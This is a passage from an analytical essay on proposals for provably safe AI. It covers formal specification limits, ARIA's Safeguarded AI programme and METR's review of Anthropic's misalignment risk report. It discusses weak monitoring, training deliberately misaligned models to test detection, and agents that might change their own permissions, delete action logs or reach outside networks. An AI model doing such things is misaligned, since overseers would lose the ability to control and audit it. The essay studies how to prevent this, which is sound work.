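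The two sides largely agree that safety is hard to define formally for chatbots. Dickson points out that a true photograph can mislead out of context, and that a developer cannot know where a reply will end up or whose mind to model. Ammann concedes that natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety, and sees more promise in power grids, supply chains and research processes. The proposal would therefore exclude the most widely used kind of AI product, or restrict it to tasks where someone can state the permitted outcomes.

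Even a good model needs data about the current situation. Dickson gives the example of a project that mapped a millionth of a human brain and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Mapping a whole brain at that level of detail would produce about a billion times more data than a terabyte drive can hold. Ammann answers that only an exact prediction needs complete data, and that a cautious model can allow for whatever is unknown. This works, but it leads the verifier to reject more plans. If the grid operator knows only that demand lies between 20 and 60, the plan with u = 80 could produce a load of 108, so the verifier has to reject it. Missing data therefore need not make the guarantee false, but if the model allowed for every possibility, the verifier would have to reject every plan.

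A proof may also fail to describe the machine actually in use. Dickson asks how anyone would know that the computer in front of them matches the one in the proof, without defects or secret backdoors. Ammann suggests tamper-resistant hardware and cryptographic methods that tie a certificate to a particular system. These would help most with substitution and tampering, but they would not remove rounding differences between a verified network and the program that runs.

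### What better theorem provers change

Dickson also predicted that AI would help too late. AI might soon find proofs, but modelling and specification are harder and come first, and AI capable of doing them might already be dangerous. Ammann expected AI assistants to speed up all three tasks and pointed to progress on miniF2F, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the success rate had risen from 26 to 63 percent in a year.

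The optimists were right about AI's ability to find proofs, and if anything too cautious. In 2026 AI systems settle open questions in research mathematics and write proofs that a computer checks. In verification research, Ladner and Althoff used AI to formalize the proofs in their GPT-2 paper in the proof assistant Lean. *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe* (2026) uses language models to help prove that AI-written programs for graphics processors meet their specifications. The method exposed faulty programs that had passed both ordinary tests and checks that assume exact arithmetic.

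The same paper calls matching the formal claim to the code a key bottleneck. A conjecture in mathematics already has an exact statement, which experts have often discussed for decades, but for an AI system in a hospital, writing the statement is most of the work. A prover may show that a dosing plan satisfies a rule without revealing that the rule omits a drug interaction. Better provers also cannot prove false properties, such as the claim that GPT-2's predictions remain stable under every synonym substitution. Some true properties of networks probably have no short proof.

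AI can help with models and specifications too. Ammann suggests that it could search for surprising consequences of a draft rule, which would help people notice what they forgot, while the final text stays short and clear enough for them to audit. This seems the most useful way to apply the new abilities. But success is harder to measure than in mathematics, because no program can check that a description of a hospital is complete. If the same AI system wrote the plan, the rule and the world model, the same misunderstanding could appear in all three, and the plan would still pass verification.

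A defender could add that engineers can design new systems so that their properties can be proved, and so nobody has to verify arbitrary ones. The controllers trained together with their Lyapunov functions show that this works for small machines. Hatfield-Dodds welcomes AI-assisted verification of software but does not consider it a substitute for work on AI safety. He thinks a plan to build only verified tools instead of generally capable AI would not be competitive.

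### A research programme that changed direction

The largest test of the proposal was to be Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple founded at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). It planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would check other AI systems' actions against a world model and a specification. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, one non-profit organisation was to receive £18 million to develop the necessary machine learning. Other teams would apply the gatekeeper to energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications.

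ARIA has since dropped that plan for the £18 million part. It has instead expanded the work on mathematical tools and moved its main focus for applications to cybersecurity. ARIA attributes the change to the rapid progress of the most advanced AI. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser, and Ammann directs the programme. ARIA's new plan, *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, describes an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents could use to produce formally verified products quickly and at scale.

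ARIA never had the chance to test the original idea at full scale, so the change does not refute it. The change moves the effort to a field where the obstacles are smaller. A program's behaviour follows from its code, so the world model is largely available already, and a rule such as "no user can read another user's files" is fairly easy to state. Ammann had argued before the change that verified software would be worth having by itself, because it could remove the flaws that attackers exploit. That is a good reason for the work, but verified software protects other systems from a powerful AI without proving anything about how the AI itself will behave.

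### What developers rely on instead

Developers of the most capable models support their safety claims with tests, monitoring and argument. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, claimed in a risk report that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from its models being misaligned, meaning that they pursue aims their developer did not intend. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* in October 2026.

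METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because safeguards or training had made them safe. It judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

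In a verifier's terms, this is an "unknown" with a favourable guess. Under a rule that strictly refused deployment on "unknown", Anthropic would have had to prove that its models cause no catastrophe in any situation they might meet. Nobody can state that property formally, let alone prove it. The rule would have kept Anthropic's models and every comparable model from other companies out of use indefinitely, however low the actual risk.

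A less literal rule would require evidence strong enough to rule out misalignment with confidence, and METR's verdict suggests that the report would have failed. Anthropic would then have had to show that its methods find misalignment when it is present. It could do this by training some models to be misaligned and testing whether investigators can identify them without being told which they are. This resembles planting counterexamples to test whether a verifier is sound, and it has the same weakness, since natural faults may be harder to find than planted ones. Anthropic might also have had to strengthen its monitoring before release. These conditions are demanding, but a company could meet them.

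The decision rule from the earlier section, to refuse when pH > B, helps less here than it did for aircraft. Suppose a model's benefit is $100 billion. If the chance p of a catastrophe is 1 in 100, refusal is the better choice once the harm exceeds $10 trillion, which it easily could in a global catastrophe. If p is 1 in 10,000, the harm has to exceed $1,000 trillion, several times the world's annual output. The decision therefore depends on whether p is closer to 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000, and METR doubted that the methods behind the report could detect a higher risk. METR's favourable guess also depends on limited capabilities, so it would need to be revised for each more capable model.

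A rule could instead demand proofs about the software around the model. A developer could specify, for example, that an AI agent cannot change its own permissions, delete the record of its actions, or reach an outside network except through one monitored channel. These are properties of ordinary programs, and the better provers of 2026 make proving them more practical. If a prover returned "unknown" for one of these properties, the developer could withhold the related permission and still deploy the model for other work. The proofs would not cover harm that passes through the permitted channels, such as bad advice that a person follows or faulty code that a reviewer accepts.
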